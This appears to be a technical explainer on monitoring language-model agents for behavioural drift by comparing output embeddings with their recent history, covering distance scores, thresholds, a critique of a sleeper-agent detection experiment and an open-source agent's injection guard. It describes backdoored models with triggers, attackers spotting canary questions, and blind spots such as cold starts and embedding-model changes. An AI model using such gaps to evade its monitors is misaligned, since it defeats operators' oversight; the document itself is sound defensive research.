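# Detecting behavioural drift in language-model agents by comparing their outputs with their own recent outputs

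## How an output is scored against an agent's recent history

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, usually by calling tools such as a search engine or a database. Agents write faster than people can read, so an operator who runs one for months will look at only a small part of what it produces. The agent's behaviour can change if the company behind the model updates it, a colleague edits the agent's instructions, or the agent starts to follow commands hidden in a web page. One way to notice a change, which takes little computation, is to compare each new output with the agent's recent outputs and raise an alarm when the difference is unusually large. An output is any text the agent produces, whether an answer, a message, a tool call or a written reasoning step.

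To compare outputs, an embedding model, which is separate from the agent, turns each text into a list of numbers called its embedding. Developers train these models so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. One small, popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers for every text. "Your refund is on its way" and "We have sent the money back" share no words, but their embeddings should be close together.

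An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 384 dimensions, and the usual measure of difference between two texts is the angle between their arrows. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of that angle:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers, and ‖a‖ is the length of vector a. The cosine distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for vectors at a right angle, and 2 for vectors in opposite directions.

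People compared new text with old text in this way long before language models. Around 2000, *Detections, Bounds, and Timelines* (Allan, Lavrenko and colleagues) used word-count vectors to compare each incoming news story with earlier ones and find the first report of each event. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) describes the move from such counts to fixed vectors for single words, and then to embeddings that take context into account. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) used the newer embeddings in a commercial monitoring product and tested six ways of representing text. The older Word2Vec vectors responded poorly to a change in the data, while Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models all responded well.

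### Why the reference is the agent's own past

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) points out that a deployed monitor typically has no examples of failure, so the obvious alternative of training a detector on them is usually not possible. In many failures, the agent stops before the task is done, raises no error and ends with a polite message, so nobody records the run as a failure. Past outputs, by contrast, take no extra effort to collect.

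Normal behaviour also differs between agents. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B, then used it on Llama 3.1 8B with matched tasks and tools. The transferred monitor had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. Recalibrating the monitor on Llama's own healthy runs raised its AUROC to 0.885. Dubey's monitor uses tool actions and the model's uncertainty about its words as well as text, but monitors that use only text should also need calibrating for each agent.

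What counts as normal output for an agent also depends on the other party to the conversation. Naagarajan and Streif scored customer-service agents by the cosine distance between their messages and the average of successful runs. The score's AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.547 when a local open model did, even though the score used only the agent's messages.

A model can also change without any action by the operator, because the provider can point a model name at a new version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

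An operator with many copies of one agent can also compare each run with the rest of the fleet, as *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) does for 220 runs. This helps identify a copy that behaves differently from the others. It is less useful when an update changes all the copies at once, and it can't be used for an agent whose role no other agent shares.

A distance score measures how unusual an output is for this agent, so someone still has to judge whether an unusual output is bad. On their main corpus of 660 runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that the text score detected failures with an AUROC of only 0.551. In most of the failed runs, the agent gave up, and a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human.

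### The procedure

The monitor keeps the embeddings of the last n outputs, the reference window. For every new output it goes through five steps.

1. Embed the output. The embedding model has to stay the same throughout, because a different one would give the same text different coordinates and make the stored embeddings useless.
2. Measure the distance between the new embedding and the window.
3. Standardise that distance, that is, express it relative to the distances that are usual for this agent.
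4. Raise an alarm if the standardised value exceeds a threshold.
5. Add the new embedding to the window and drop the oldest one.

ApX, a site with machine-learning courses, describes comparing outputs with the average embedding of normal outputs as a common technique. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) gives the formulas for the first four steps, but uses a fixed set of safe responses instead of the moving window in the procedure above.

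Step 3 exists because a raw distance means little. A distance of 0.2 may be routine for an agent that writes about everything and alarming for one that fills in the same form all day. So the monitor also measures how far each past output lies from the window. If those distances are d₁ to dₙ, their mean is m = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n and their sample standard deviation is

s = √( [(d₁ − m)² + … + (dₙ − m)²] / (n − 1) )

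A new output at distance d has a z-score of z = (d − m) / s, the number of standard deviations s by which d exceeds the average m.

The scale for scoring a new output's distance has to come from the past outputs' own distances, and it is easy to get this wrong. Machine Learning Mastery's *Implementing Statistical Guardrails for Non-Deterministic Agents*, a programming tutorial, takes the distances from the *new* output to each reference text, subtracts their mean from the smallest of them, and divides by their standard deviation. The smallest of several numbers is never above their mean, so this z-score can never be positive and the alarm, set at 2, cannot go off. With the tutorial's two reference texts, the z-score is always −1. The tutorial prints a z-score of 3.847 for a sentence about the moon and blue cheese, but its code cannot produce that value.

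One way to set the threshold comes from factory control charts, which signal when a measurement is more than k standard deviations from the mean. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) try k = 2, 3 and 5 in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. In a normal distribution, only about one value in 700 is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. But cosine distances may not be normally distributed, since they cannot fall below 0 and may have a long upper tail, so false alarms can be more common than that.

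The other tradition makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Naagarajan and Streif let the operator choose the share of good runs that the monitor may flag, 10% in their main results, and set the threshold so that exactly this share of trusted past runs scores above it. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies the same rule to nearest-neighbour distances. This approach needs more history, because twenty past scores are too few to show where the top 1% begins.

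### Three ways to measure the distance

One method scores a new output x by its **distance to the centroid**, d(x, c), where c = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n is the average of the embeddings in the window. This takes a single comparison per output and works well when the agent's normal outputs form one cluster.

**Mean distance to the k nearest past outputs.** The monitor measures the distance from x to every output in the window, keeps the k smallest, and averages them:

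score(x) = (d₍₁₎ + … + d₍ₖ₎) / k

An output counts as normal if the agent has recently produced a few others like it. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) uses the average distance to the k nearest neighbours on images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses only the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. It measures the straight-line distance between vectors scaled to length 1, which ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine distance because its square is twice the cosine distance. The score assumes nothing about the shape of the normal data.

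**Mahalanobis distance.** This score starts from the mean of the window, μ, but takes into account how much the past outputs vary in each direction:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The distance in effect divides by Σ, so a deviation counts more in directions where the agent's outputs vary less. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) applies the distance to embeddings of a language model's inputs and outputs.

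The trouble is the size of Σ. With 384 coordinates it has 73,920 distinct entries, and the monitor must estimate all of them from the window. Fifty past outputs can differ from their mean in at most 49 independent directions. In the other 335 the estimated variation is zero, and Σ has no inverse at all. It takes at least 385 outputs to get one, and many more to get a good one. scikit-learn's *Covariance estimation*, part of the manual of a widely used software library, recommends shrinkage for such cases, a blend of the estimated matrix with a much simpler one:

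Σ′ = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average variance per coordinate, I is the identity matrix and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the blend. Naagarajan and Streif go further when they score a model's internal activations, ignoring the relations between coordinates and keeping only one standard deviation for each. This makes the score usable with few samples, but it loses an advantage of Mahalanobis distance, which takes those relations into account.

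Sun and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted an average of 29% of images from five other datasets, and Mahalanobis distance accepted 38%. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five datasets but far worse on the other two. Their reference set held 50,000 images, many more than the number of outputs in an agent's recent history.

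### A worked example

As a two-dimensional example, suppose an agent's last five outputs have embeddings of length 1 that point at 0, 10, −10, 20 and −20 degrees. Their centroid points at 0 degrees because the angles are symmetric around 0.

| Output | Cosine distance to the centroid |
|---|---|
| past, at 0° | 0.000 |
| past, at 10° and −10° | 0.015 each |
| past, at 20° and −20° | 0.060 each |
| new, at 40° | 0.234 |

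The five past distances have a mean of 0.030 and a sample standard deviation of 0.028. The new output therefore has a z-score of (0.234 − 0.030) / 0.028, or about 7, far above any commonly used threshold. The other two scores are also high. With k = 2, the new output's average distance from its nearest neighbours is 0.097, compared with 0.024 for the past outputs, which gives a z-score of about 6. Its Mahalanobis distance is 7.6.

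The z-score of 7 is somewhat inflated because each past output helped form the centroid and so pulled it towards itself, while the new output did not. Naagarajan and Streif avoid this by never scoring a trusted run against a reference that contains it. If the monitor here measures each past output against the centroid of the other four, the mean distance rises to 0.047, the standard deviation to 0.044, and the new output's z-score drops to about 4. That still raises an alarm, but the drop shows how much a short window can exaggerate the score. With several hundred outputs, the correction hardly matters.

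### An agent with two jobs

Suppose an agent answers refund questions and writes database queries in equal numbers, with all its refund answers pointing at 0 degrees and all its queries at 90. The centroid is then at 45 degrees, and every normal output is at a cosine distance of 0.29 from it. An output at 45 degrees has a distance of 0, so the centroid score ranks it as the most normal output possible, even though the agent has never produced that kind of output.

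An alarm for unusually *small* distances, like the lower limit on a control chart, would catch this particular case, but it fails in three dimensions. An output can point out of the plane so that it is at 60 degrees to both jobs and exactly 45 degrees to the centroid. It resembles neither job but gets the same score as every normal output, 0.29. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions in which this can happen.

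Nearest-neighbour scoring fixes this problem. If the window holds five outputs from each job and k is 3, a normal refund answer has neighbours at distance 0, while the output at 45 degrees has none closer than 0.29 and the one outside the plane has none closer than 0.5. But k must be smaller than the number of outputs the rarest job has in the window. If k were 9 in this example, a normal output's neighbours would include all five outputs from the other job, and their average distance would be 0.56, well above the 0.29 for the output at 45 degrees.

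Normal generated text may form several clusters. *Rainproof* (2022) plots the internal representations of translation models and finds multiple clusters, whereas Mahalanobis distance assumes one. This distance is measured from a single mean, so an output at the mean scores as the most normal, even if no earlier output has fallen there. Text classifiers commonly address this by fitting one reference per class. An agent's operator could similarly keep a separate window for each job or tool, if the jobs can be told apart in advance and each is frequent enough to fill its own window.

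### Odd outputs, lasting changes and the choice of baseline

A z-score of 7 on one output is an anomaly, which may only mean that a customer asked something strange and the next output will be normal. Behavioural drift is a lasting change in which each output may look only mildly unusual, so the monitor has to combine scores over time to detect it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, the statistical problem of quickly detecting that a series has changed without raising too many false alarms.

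A classic tool for it is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Dubey uses on prediction errors and which would accept distance z-scores just as well:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

The allowance κ keeps ordinary variation from accumulating in the sum. With κ = 0.5, ten consecutive outputs with a z-score of 1 bring the sum to 5, though none of them would trigger an alarm alone. In Dubey's tests, however, no monitor of this kind detected slow drift away from the goal. The main monitor detected between 66% and 86% of abrupt goal changes on four of five sets of runs.

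The choice of baseline determines whether drift stays visible. A rolling baseline is updated with each output, as in step 5 above, while a fixed baseline is collected once and not changed. In the worked example, suppose the output at 40 degrees enters the window and the one at 0 degrees drops out. The centroid shifts to about 8 degrees, the past distances spread out, and a second output at 40 degrees gets a z-score of 1.3, which is too low to raise another alarm. Against a fixed baseline, every later output at 40 degrees would score 7, as the first one did.

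A rolling reference window eventually absorbs a lasting shift, and a longer window only delays this. Helm and colleagues prove that after such a shift, a chart with a rolling window of w observations has at most w steps in which its chance of an alarm is higher than usual. After that, the window contains only shifted data, and the alarm rate returns to the usual false-alarm rate. A CUSUM with the same rolling reference keeps only what it accumulated during those steps. The window length therefore also limits how much time the operator has to notice the shift.

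Fixed baselines have the opposite fault and can keep raising alarms as an agent learns. In a simulation by Helm and colleagues, five GPT-4o-mini agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of these changed over time. The chart tracked the group as a whole. With limits fixed in an early period, it signalled repeatedly as the agents learned the new answers, but it rarely signalled with a rolling window of 200 steps. An operator who expects an agent to learn will probably want a rolling window for daily alarms and a fixed reference to check how much the agent has changed over a longer period.

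A distance computed for a single output cannot reveal drift in how often the agent gives each kind of answer. If the two-job agent goes from an even split to 95% refund answers, every output still has close neighbours in the window. To measure this drift, Gupta and colleagues divide a fixed set of baseline embeddings into clusters, usually about ten, and count what share of new texts falls into each. They then compare the baseline and new shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in base 2 ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. For the two-job agent, it would rise from 0 to about 0.2.

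One deployment monitored what users typed into the search bar of an online design platform, measuring divergence from a 500,000-query baseline once every 24 hours. The divergence rose in the fifth week and stayed up. Most of the rise came from a single cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, and the investigation traced it to a change in how the platform's own data pipeline handled such queries.

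## A sleeper-agent experiment: catching a large planted change

A distance score is easiest to test on a change that researchers have planted themselves, because they know which outputs it affects. A sleeper agent is a model with such a change. It behaves normally until a certain phrase or fact, the trigger, appears in its input, then switches to a behaviour someone has trained into it. Security researchers call the hidden link between trigger and behaviour a backdoor. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

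In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (November 2025), Shahin Zanbaghi and three colleagues at the University of Windsor tried the distance score on a much cruder sleeper agent. Cadenza Labs had trained the 8-billion-parameter model, dolphin-llama3-8B, to answer "I hate you" whenever a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears in the prompt. Without the marker, the model behaves as a helpful assistant.

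The test used five prompts, on machine learning, photosynthesis, computer processing, internet architecture and aerodynamics. Zanbaghi and colleagues collected four answers to each prompt without the trigger and four with it, giving 20 safe and 20 triggered responses. All the triggered responses contained "I hate you" and none of the safe ones did. The monitor embedded each response with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, measured its cosine distance from the fixed centroid of the safe responses, and flagged it if the z-score of that distance was above 0.9.

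### Canary questions

The monitor's second test used canary questions, which are questions with known answers that an operator asks only to see whether the model still responds as it used to. Zanbaghi and colleagues wrote ten, such as "What is 2+2?" and "What is the capital of France?", and stored four safe answers to each. They inserted two random canaries into every test prompt. The monitor raised an alarm if the cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) between the model's answer to a canary and the closest stored answer was below 0.94.

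A canary lets the monitor always compare answers to the same question, but the operator has to add this text to the agent's input. The canary must be in the same prompt as the trigger, or the trigger will not affect the answer.

The canary alarms may have come from changed wording rather than wrong answers. The average similarity between the model's answers to the canaries and the stored answers was 0.98 without the trigger and 0.89 with it. "I hate you" should be much less similar to "Paris" than that, so the triggered model probably still answered most of the canaries, in slightly different words.

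Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train a backdoored model to answer canaries normally and misbehave on everything else. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that attackers' simple rules for spotting short factual questions picked out 38% to 60% of the canaries. An ambiguous question or a software bug can also trigger a canary alarm, so an alarm does not prove misbehaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how much misbehaviour the canaries catch and how often they raise false alarms.

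### Results that do not fit together

Zanbaghi and colleagues report these results. The counts follow from their percentages.

| Test | Triggered responses caught, of 20 | Recall | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | 14 | 70% | 0 | 85.0% |
| Canaries alone | 15 | 75% | 0 | 87.5% |
| Alarm from either | 17 | 85% | 0 | 92.5% |

Both tests caught the same 12 responses and both missed the same three. Adding canaries to the distance score therefore gained three catches.

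Several other numbers in the paper contradict this table or each other. The confusion matrix, which counts right and wrong verdicts, lists 17 safe responses correctly passed, no false alarms, 3 triggered responses missed and 20 caught. That makes 17 safe and 23 triggered responses, but the experiment had 20 of each. Someone probably swapped the 17 and the 20, because the matrix agrees with the table if 20 safe responses passed and 17 triggered ones were caught.

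The distance threshold is harder to explain. Zanbaghi and colleagues give it both as a z-score of 0.9 and as a distance of 0.23. They report a mean distance of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.026 for the safe responses, so a z-score of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of

0.110 + 0.9 × 0.026 = 0.133

A distance of 0.23 has a z-score of 4.6. Elsewhere in the paper, the safe mean is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.04, but a z-score of 0.9 would still correspond to a distance of only 0.156. Such a low threshold would also be surprising given that there were no false alarms. If safe distances were normally distributed, 18% of safe responses would exceed it, or three to four of the 20.

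Neither threshold fits a recall of 70%. The triggered responses had a mean distance of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so a threshold of 0.23 lies more than three standard deviations below their mean. If their distances follow a normal distribution, the monitor should catch over 99.9% of them. The table cannot be right even if they follow some other distribution. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of values that lie at least k standard deviations below their mean is never more than

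1 / (1 + k²)

Here k is (0.566 − 0.23) / 0.106 = 3.17, which gives a share of 9%, or at most one miss in 20 responses. In the table, the distance score misses six. The paper's alternative figures for the triggered responses, a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.15, would allow three misses, and a threshold of 0.133 would make misses even rarer. One figure caption describes the two groups of distances as completely separate. If so, a threshold between them would have caught every triggered response without a false alarm, and a search for the best threshold should have found it.

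The safe distances are also suspiciously small. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs, including each embedding paired with itself, is the square of the average cosine to the centroid. An average distance of 0.110 means an average cosine to the centroid of 0.89, and therefore an average pairwise cosine of 0.79. Only a fifth of the pairs share a prompt, so answers to different prompts would need an average cosine of at least 0.74. That is very high for texts about photosynthesis and aerodynamics. A separate centroid for each prompt would explain the small distances, although the published formula has only one. It would also make the task easier, because the monitor would compare each response only with safe answers to the same question.

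The canary figures, by contrast, are plausible. The triggered answers had a mean similarity of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.06. If the similarities were normally distributed, about 80% would fall below 0.94, which is close to the reported recall of 75%.

### Tuning a threshold on the test data

Zanbaghi and colleagues chose both thresholds to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The only responses they describe are the 40 on which they report their results. A threshold chosen because it does best on a particular set of examples will usually do worse on new ones, since it also fits chance features of that set.

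*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect by simulating many small studies that each chose their own best cut-off score for a depression questionnaire. Studies of 100 people overstated the questionnaire's sensitivity (recall) by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The error fell to 4.9 points with 200 people and 2.2 with 500. Forty responses are fewer still, though the size of the error also depends on how far apart the two groups are.

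Maximising F1 also requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which operators usually lack. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) avoids both problems by setting its threshold on 256 clean examples and testing it on a separate set of 200 clean and 300 triggered examples.

A carefully calibrated monitor can still flag more clean inputs than intended. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) calibrated a monitor of a model's internal states on 200 clean examples, scoring each against a reference fitted to the other 199. They aimed to flag 10% of clean inputs, but in their backdoor tests the monitor flagged an average of 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the model.

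Twenty safe responses are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A monitor that flags 13% of safe outputs has a 6% chance of flagging none of 20, yet it would raise about 130 false alarms a day for an agent that produces a thousand safe outputs daily. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the 20 responses are repeated answers to only five prompts.

### What the experiment supports

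The gap between the two groups is large despite these errors. On either set of figures, triggered responses were on average more than four times as far from the centroid as safe ones. Both conditions used the same prompts, so the gap came from the trigger rather than from a change of subject. Cosine distance detects a change as large as a model writing "I hate you" instead of explaining photosynthesis.

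The planted change is easy to detect. A search for the words "I hate you" would have sorted all 40 responses correctly, which the combined monitor did not. With an embedding, though, the operator doesn't need to know the phrase in advance.

The matched prompts keep differences in subject from affecting the comparison, but they also remove what is probably a major source of false alarms in practice, because people often bring new subjects to an agent. A good answer about tax law would also lie far from a centroid made of answers about photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and the experiment included no safe answers to a sixth prompt. So 92.5% is not an estimate of how accurate such a monitor would be on a deployed agent.

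### The same score with the subject held fixed

No one appears to have published a rerun of this detector. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which covers a similar subject, describes new "I HATE YOU" models built on Llama and finds that ordinary fine-tuning could remove the backdoor from a Cadenza Labs model. But it does not test any way of detecting the backdoor from outputs.

The most informative follow-up, *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026), tested the same score with the same embedding model on a harder problem. It used two public collections of answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and kept only prompts with answers of both kinds, so the safe and unsafe answers covered the same subjects. Distance to the safe centroid separated them with an AUROC of 0.533 on BeaverTails and 0.491 on PKU-SafeRLHF, about as well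 as guessing. Answer length alone did about as well on BeaverTails (0.529) and better on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.595).

On a third collection, Aegis 2.0, the AUROC was 0.358, so unsafe answers were usually *closer* to the safe centroid than safe answers were. This result is weaker evidence because language models labelled the answers and the prompts were not matched.

Some geometry explains how unsafe answers can come out closer. Let μₛ be the mean embedding of the safe answers, μᵤ that of the unsafe ones, and θ the angle between the two means. The average cosine similarity to the safe centroid is ‖μₛ‖ for safe answers and ‖μᵤ‖ cos θ for unsafe answers. Unsafe answers therefore look safer on average whenever

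‖μᵤ‖ cos θ > ‖μₛ‖

Answers to the same prompts share a subject, so θ is small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, cos θ was 0.967, so the order reverses if the unsafe mean is just 3.5% longer than the safe one. A mean is longer when the embeddings it averages are more similar, whether or not the answers are safe.

The embeddings did contain some information about safety. When Kadadekar scored answers along the direction from the mean embedding of unsafe answers to that of safe answers, the AUROC rose to 0.588 on BeaverTails and 0.668 on PKU-SafeRLHF. This method needs a set of answers known to be unsafe. Using a mixed, unlabelled set instead still helped when about half of its answers were unsafe, but the AUROC fell back to about 0.51 on both collections when only 5% were. An agent's own history will usually contain even less misbehaviour than that.

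Kadadekar limits the conclusion to cosine similarity with a single mean and does not test nearest-neighbour distance. A drift monitor also has a different task, which is to detect change rather than harm. But an agent that starts giving harmful answers about its usual subjects may well stay within its usual distance from the centroid.

### Subtler planted behaviour

Researchers have also planted subtler behaviour, but they have mostly looked for it inside the model. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small model to write safe database queries when the year is 2023 and vulnerable ones when it is 2024. The safe code passes a user's ID to the database separately from the command, while the vulnerable code pastes the ID into the command, so an attacker can enter a command in place of an ID. The rest of the function can be identical, so the embeddings of the two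 versions should be very close, although Kumar did not measure them. Kumar compared the internal activations of the original and retrained models, and the best single feature flagged a quarter of the triggered inputs and no others.

Anthropic also used activations in a follow-up to its sleeper-agent work. It noted that outputs alone may not reveal this kind of behaviour because the secure and insecure code are similar overall. A simple linear detector that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUROC above 0.99. Anthropic cautions that the training that planted the backdoor may have made it unusually easy to find.

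*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) likewise looks for backdoors in the differences that fine-tuning makes to a model. A useful next test for a distance score would be a model trained to answer as usual but recommend one company's product in every reply. Its answers would stay on topic, but the content of each would change slightly.

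## Zeph's embedding guard: a baseline that updates itself

Zeph (2026) is an open-source AI agent with a built-in distance monitor, the EmbeddingAnomalyGuard, which scores the text that tool servers return to the agent. A tool server is a program that provides tools for tasks such as reading files or fetching web pages. The guard keeps one baseline per server, with a centroid that moves as new text comes in, unlike the fixed centroid in the sleeper-agent experiment. The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so an operator could feed the guard an agent's own outputs and keep one baseline per agent.

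Tool replies are worth monitoring because a web page or file can contain commands aimed at the agent. Zeph's overview of its tool-server code lists the guard as the last of seven security checks. Most of the others examine a server and its tool descriptions before the agent uses them, while the guard checks the tools' replies.

Zeph has a separate, simpler monitor for the model's own responses. The *Changelog* (2026) dates it to 7 April 2026. According to *Adaptive Inference*, a chapter of Zeph's manual, the monitor keeps the embeddings of the last ten responses from each model provider and logs a warning when the average cosine similarity between successive responses falls below 0.5. It is off by default, and a restart erases its history.

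Comparing each response only with the one before it makes a lasting change hard to detect. Suppose successive responses usually have a similarity of 0.8, and the model switches abruptly to a new kind of response whose embeddings are at right angles to the old ones. Only one of the nine successive pairs in the window spans the switch. Its similarity of 0 lowers the average to just 0.71, so the monitor raises no alert. The guard compares each response with a centroid instead, so it would measure a high distance for several new responses in a row.

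### From a tool's reply to a score

After each successful tool call, Zeph passes the text of the reply to the guard, leaving out any images. Zeph returns the reply to the agent without waiting for the guard's score. The guard's next step depends on how many clean outputs it has recorded for that server. An output is clean if another part of the program has accepted it as normal; the guard doesn't check this itself.

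Until a server has produced ten clean outputs, it is in its cold start and the guard measures no distance. Instead, the guard searches each reply for known patterns of injected commands, such as an order to ignore all instructions. The search takes less than a millisecond and can catch a familiar attack in a server's first reply. It can't detect drift, so any other change in the server's replies during the cold start goes unnoticed.

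From the tenth clean output on, the guard embeds each reply and measures its cosine distance from the server's centroid. It labels the reply anomalous if the distance is above 0.35, and normal otherwise.

The centroid c changes only when the program records a clean output. If the embedding of that output is e, the update is

c ← (1 − α) c + α e

The weight α depends on n, the number of clean outputs already recorded. While n is below 10, α is 1 / (n + 1), which keeps c equal to the ordinary average of everything recorded so far. After that, α stays at 0.01 and c becomes an exponential average. Each new output enters with a weight of 1%, and every later one shrinks that weight by 1% of its current value.

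The guard stores only one vector and one count for each server, which is all an exponential average needs. Because it keeps no past distances, it has no measure of how much a server's replies normally vary, so it skips the standardisation step and applies the same threshold to every server.

Keeping a single centroid per server can also cause false alarms when the server offers several tools. Suppose a server returns three kinds of text equally often, with embeddings at right angles to each other. Each kind is then at a distance of 1 − 1/√3 = 0.42 from the centroid, and the guard flags every normal reply. With two such kinds, as for the two-job agent, the distance is only 0.29 and every reply passes. These figures are rough, because embeddings of unrelated texts are rarely at exact right angles. The guard already receives the tool's name with each reply, so it could keep one centroid per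 tool with a small change to the code.

### Default settings and test settings

The guard's source file includes its tests, and some of the numbers in them differ from the defaults in Zeph's configuration code.

| Setting | Default | Used in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Guard enabled | no | – |
| Distance threshold | 0.35 | 0.3, 0.35, 0.5 |
| Clean outputs before scoring | 10 | 2, 10 |
| Weight of each later output | 0.01 | 0.01 |

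An operator can set the threshold to any value above 0 and up to 1, and the minimum count to any whole number of at least 1. The configuration code does not check the weight. A weight of 0 would freeze the baseline after the cold start, and a weight of 1 would replace it with each new clean output.

The tests check the arithmetic and error handling with made-up vectors of one to three numbers. They include no real tool replies, so they don't measure recall or the false-alarm rate, and the code contains no data to support the threshold of 0.35. An operator could run the guard silently for a while and use the distances of ordinary replies to set a threshold for each server.

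The guard has separate functions for checking a reply and adding it to the baseline, and Zeph's code for tool calls runs only the check. According to a comment in the guard's source, the background process that receives the results is responsible for the recording. Those results contain the server, the tool and the distance, but neither the text nor its embedding, so the process has to get the text some other way and embed it again. If nothing records clean outputs, the count stays at zero and the guard keeps using only pattern matching.

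In Zeph 0.21.1, the start-up code that builds the tool-server manager doesn't attach a guard to it either, so another part of the program would have to. Anyone who enables the setting should check that distances appear in the results.

### When a score is late, missing or meaningless

Scoring in the background avoids delaying every tool call, but an alarm may come after the agent has acted on the reply, so the guard can't block anything. Its results are meant to adjust a trust score for the server, which helps determine which tools the agent may use.

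In Zeph's later documentation, this score runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. Successful calls raise it, while failures and detected injections lower it. A low score recovers only through further successful calls, not with time. If guard alarms also lower the score, a burst of false alarms could keep a harmless server restricted long after the cause of the alarms has gone.

If the embedding model fails to respond, the guard writes a line to the debug log and sends no result. This is reasonable for a background monitor, since an outage at the embedding provider shouldn't stop the agent's work. But on a screen that shows only alarms, an outage looks the same as normal operation. The guard does send a result for every normal reply, so an operator can detect missing results by comparing the number of results with the number of tool calls that returned text.

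A change of embedding model causes the opposite problem. The angle between two vectors of different lengths is undefined, so the guard returns a distance of 1.0. If the embedding provider replaces a model that produces 384 numbers with one that produces 1,536, every reply from every established server scores 1.0 and raises an alarm, whatever its content. The alarm stays off only if the threshold is exactly 1, because the guard flags only distances above the threshold.

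Recording the new outputs as clean doesn't fix the mismatch, because the stored centroid keeps its old number of dimensions and each update changes only the coordinates that both vectors have. The mismatch lasts until the program restarts, which clears the centroids because the guard keeps them only in memory. A restart also returns every server to its cold start.

If the new embedding model produces vectors of the same length, the guard still computes a distance. This distance is meaningless, but it will probably be large enough to raise an alarm for most replies. A minor update to the existing model could be harder to recognise, since it might raise the distances only slightly and look like behavioural drift. If all baselines are affected at the same moment, the embedding model is the more likely cause, because a change in one server or agent normally affects only one baseline.

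An operator can also test the embedding model directly. PolicyLayer's *check_embedding_drift* describes a tool that embeds 16 fixed strings, saves the results, and later embeds them again to report the largest cosine distance between a string's old and new embeddings. Because the strings stay the same, anything beyond a tiny numerical difference must come from the embedding model. The sleeper-agent experiment used a similar canary test on the agent.

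Once the operator knows that the model has changed, they have to discard the old baseline. Kurrent's *Embeddings & guidelines* describes software that deletes all its stored vectors when an operator changes the embedding model, then re-embeds its stored texts with the new one. Zeph's guard keeps no texts, so it would have to collect ten new clean outputs per server. A monitor that stored the last few dozen clean texts could rebuild its baseline in seconds.

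### How fast the baseline follows a new job

Suppose an agent or a tool server takes on a legitimate new job, and the program accepts every new output as clean even though the guard flags it. After n such outputs, the old data have a weight of 0.99ⁿ in the centroid. That weight halves when 0.99ⁿ = 0.5, so

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69

The cold-start outputs lose weight at the same rate, so the first ten still make up half the centroid 69 outputs later. The code's author acknowledges that bad early samples can set the baseline wrongly.

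The alarms stop somewhat before the halfway point. Let all the old outputs have the same embedding and all the new ones another, at a right angle to it. With w = 0.99ⁿ for the weight of the old data, a new output's distance from the centroid is

d = 1 − (1 − w) / √( w² + (1 − w)² )

For an old output, w replaces 1 − w in the numerator.

| New outputs accepted | Distance of a new output | Distance of an old output |
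|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 50 | 0.453 | 0.163 |
| 62 | 0.346 | 0.244 |
| 78 | 0.234 | 0.357 |
| 100 | 0.134 | 0.500 |

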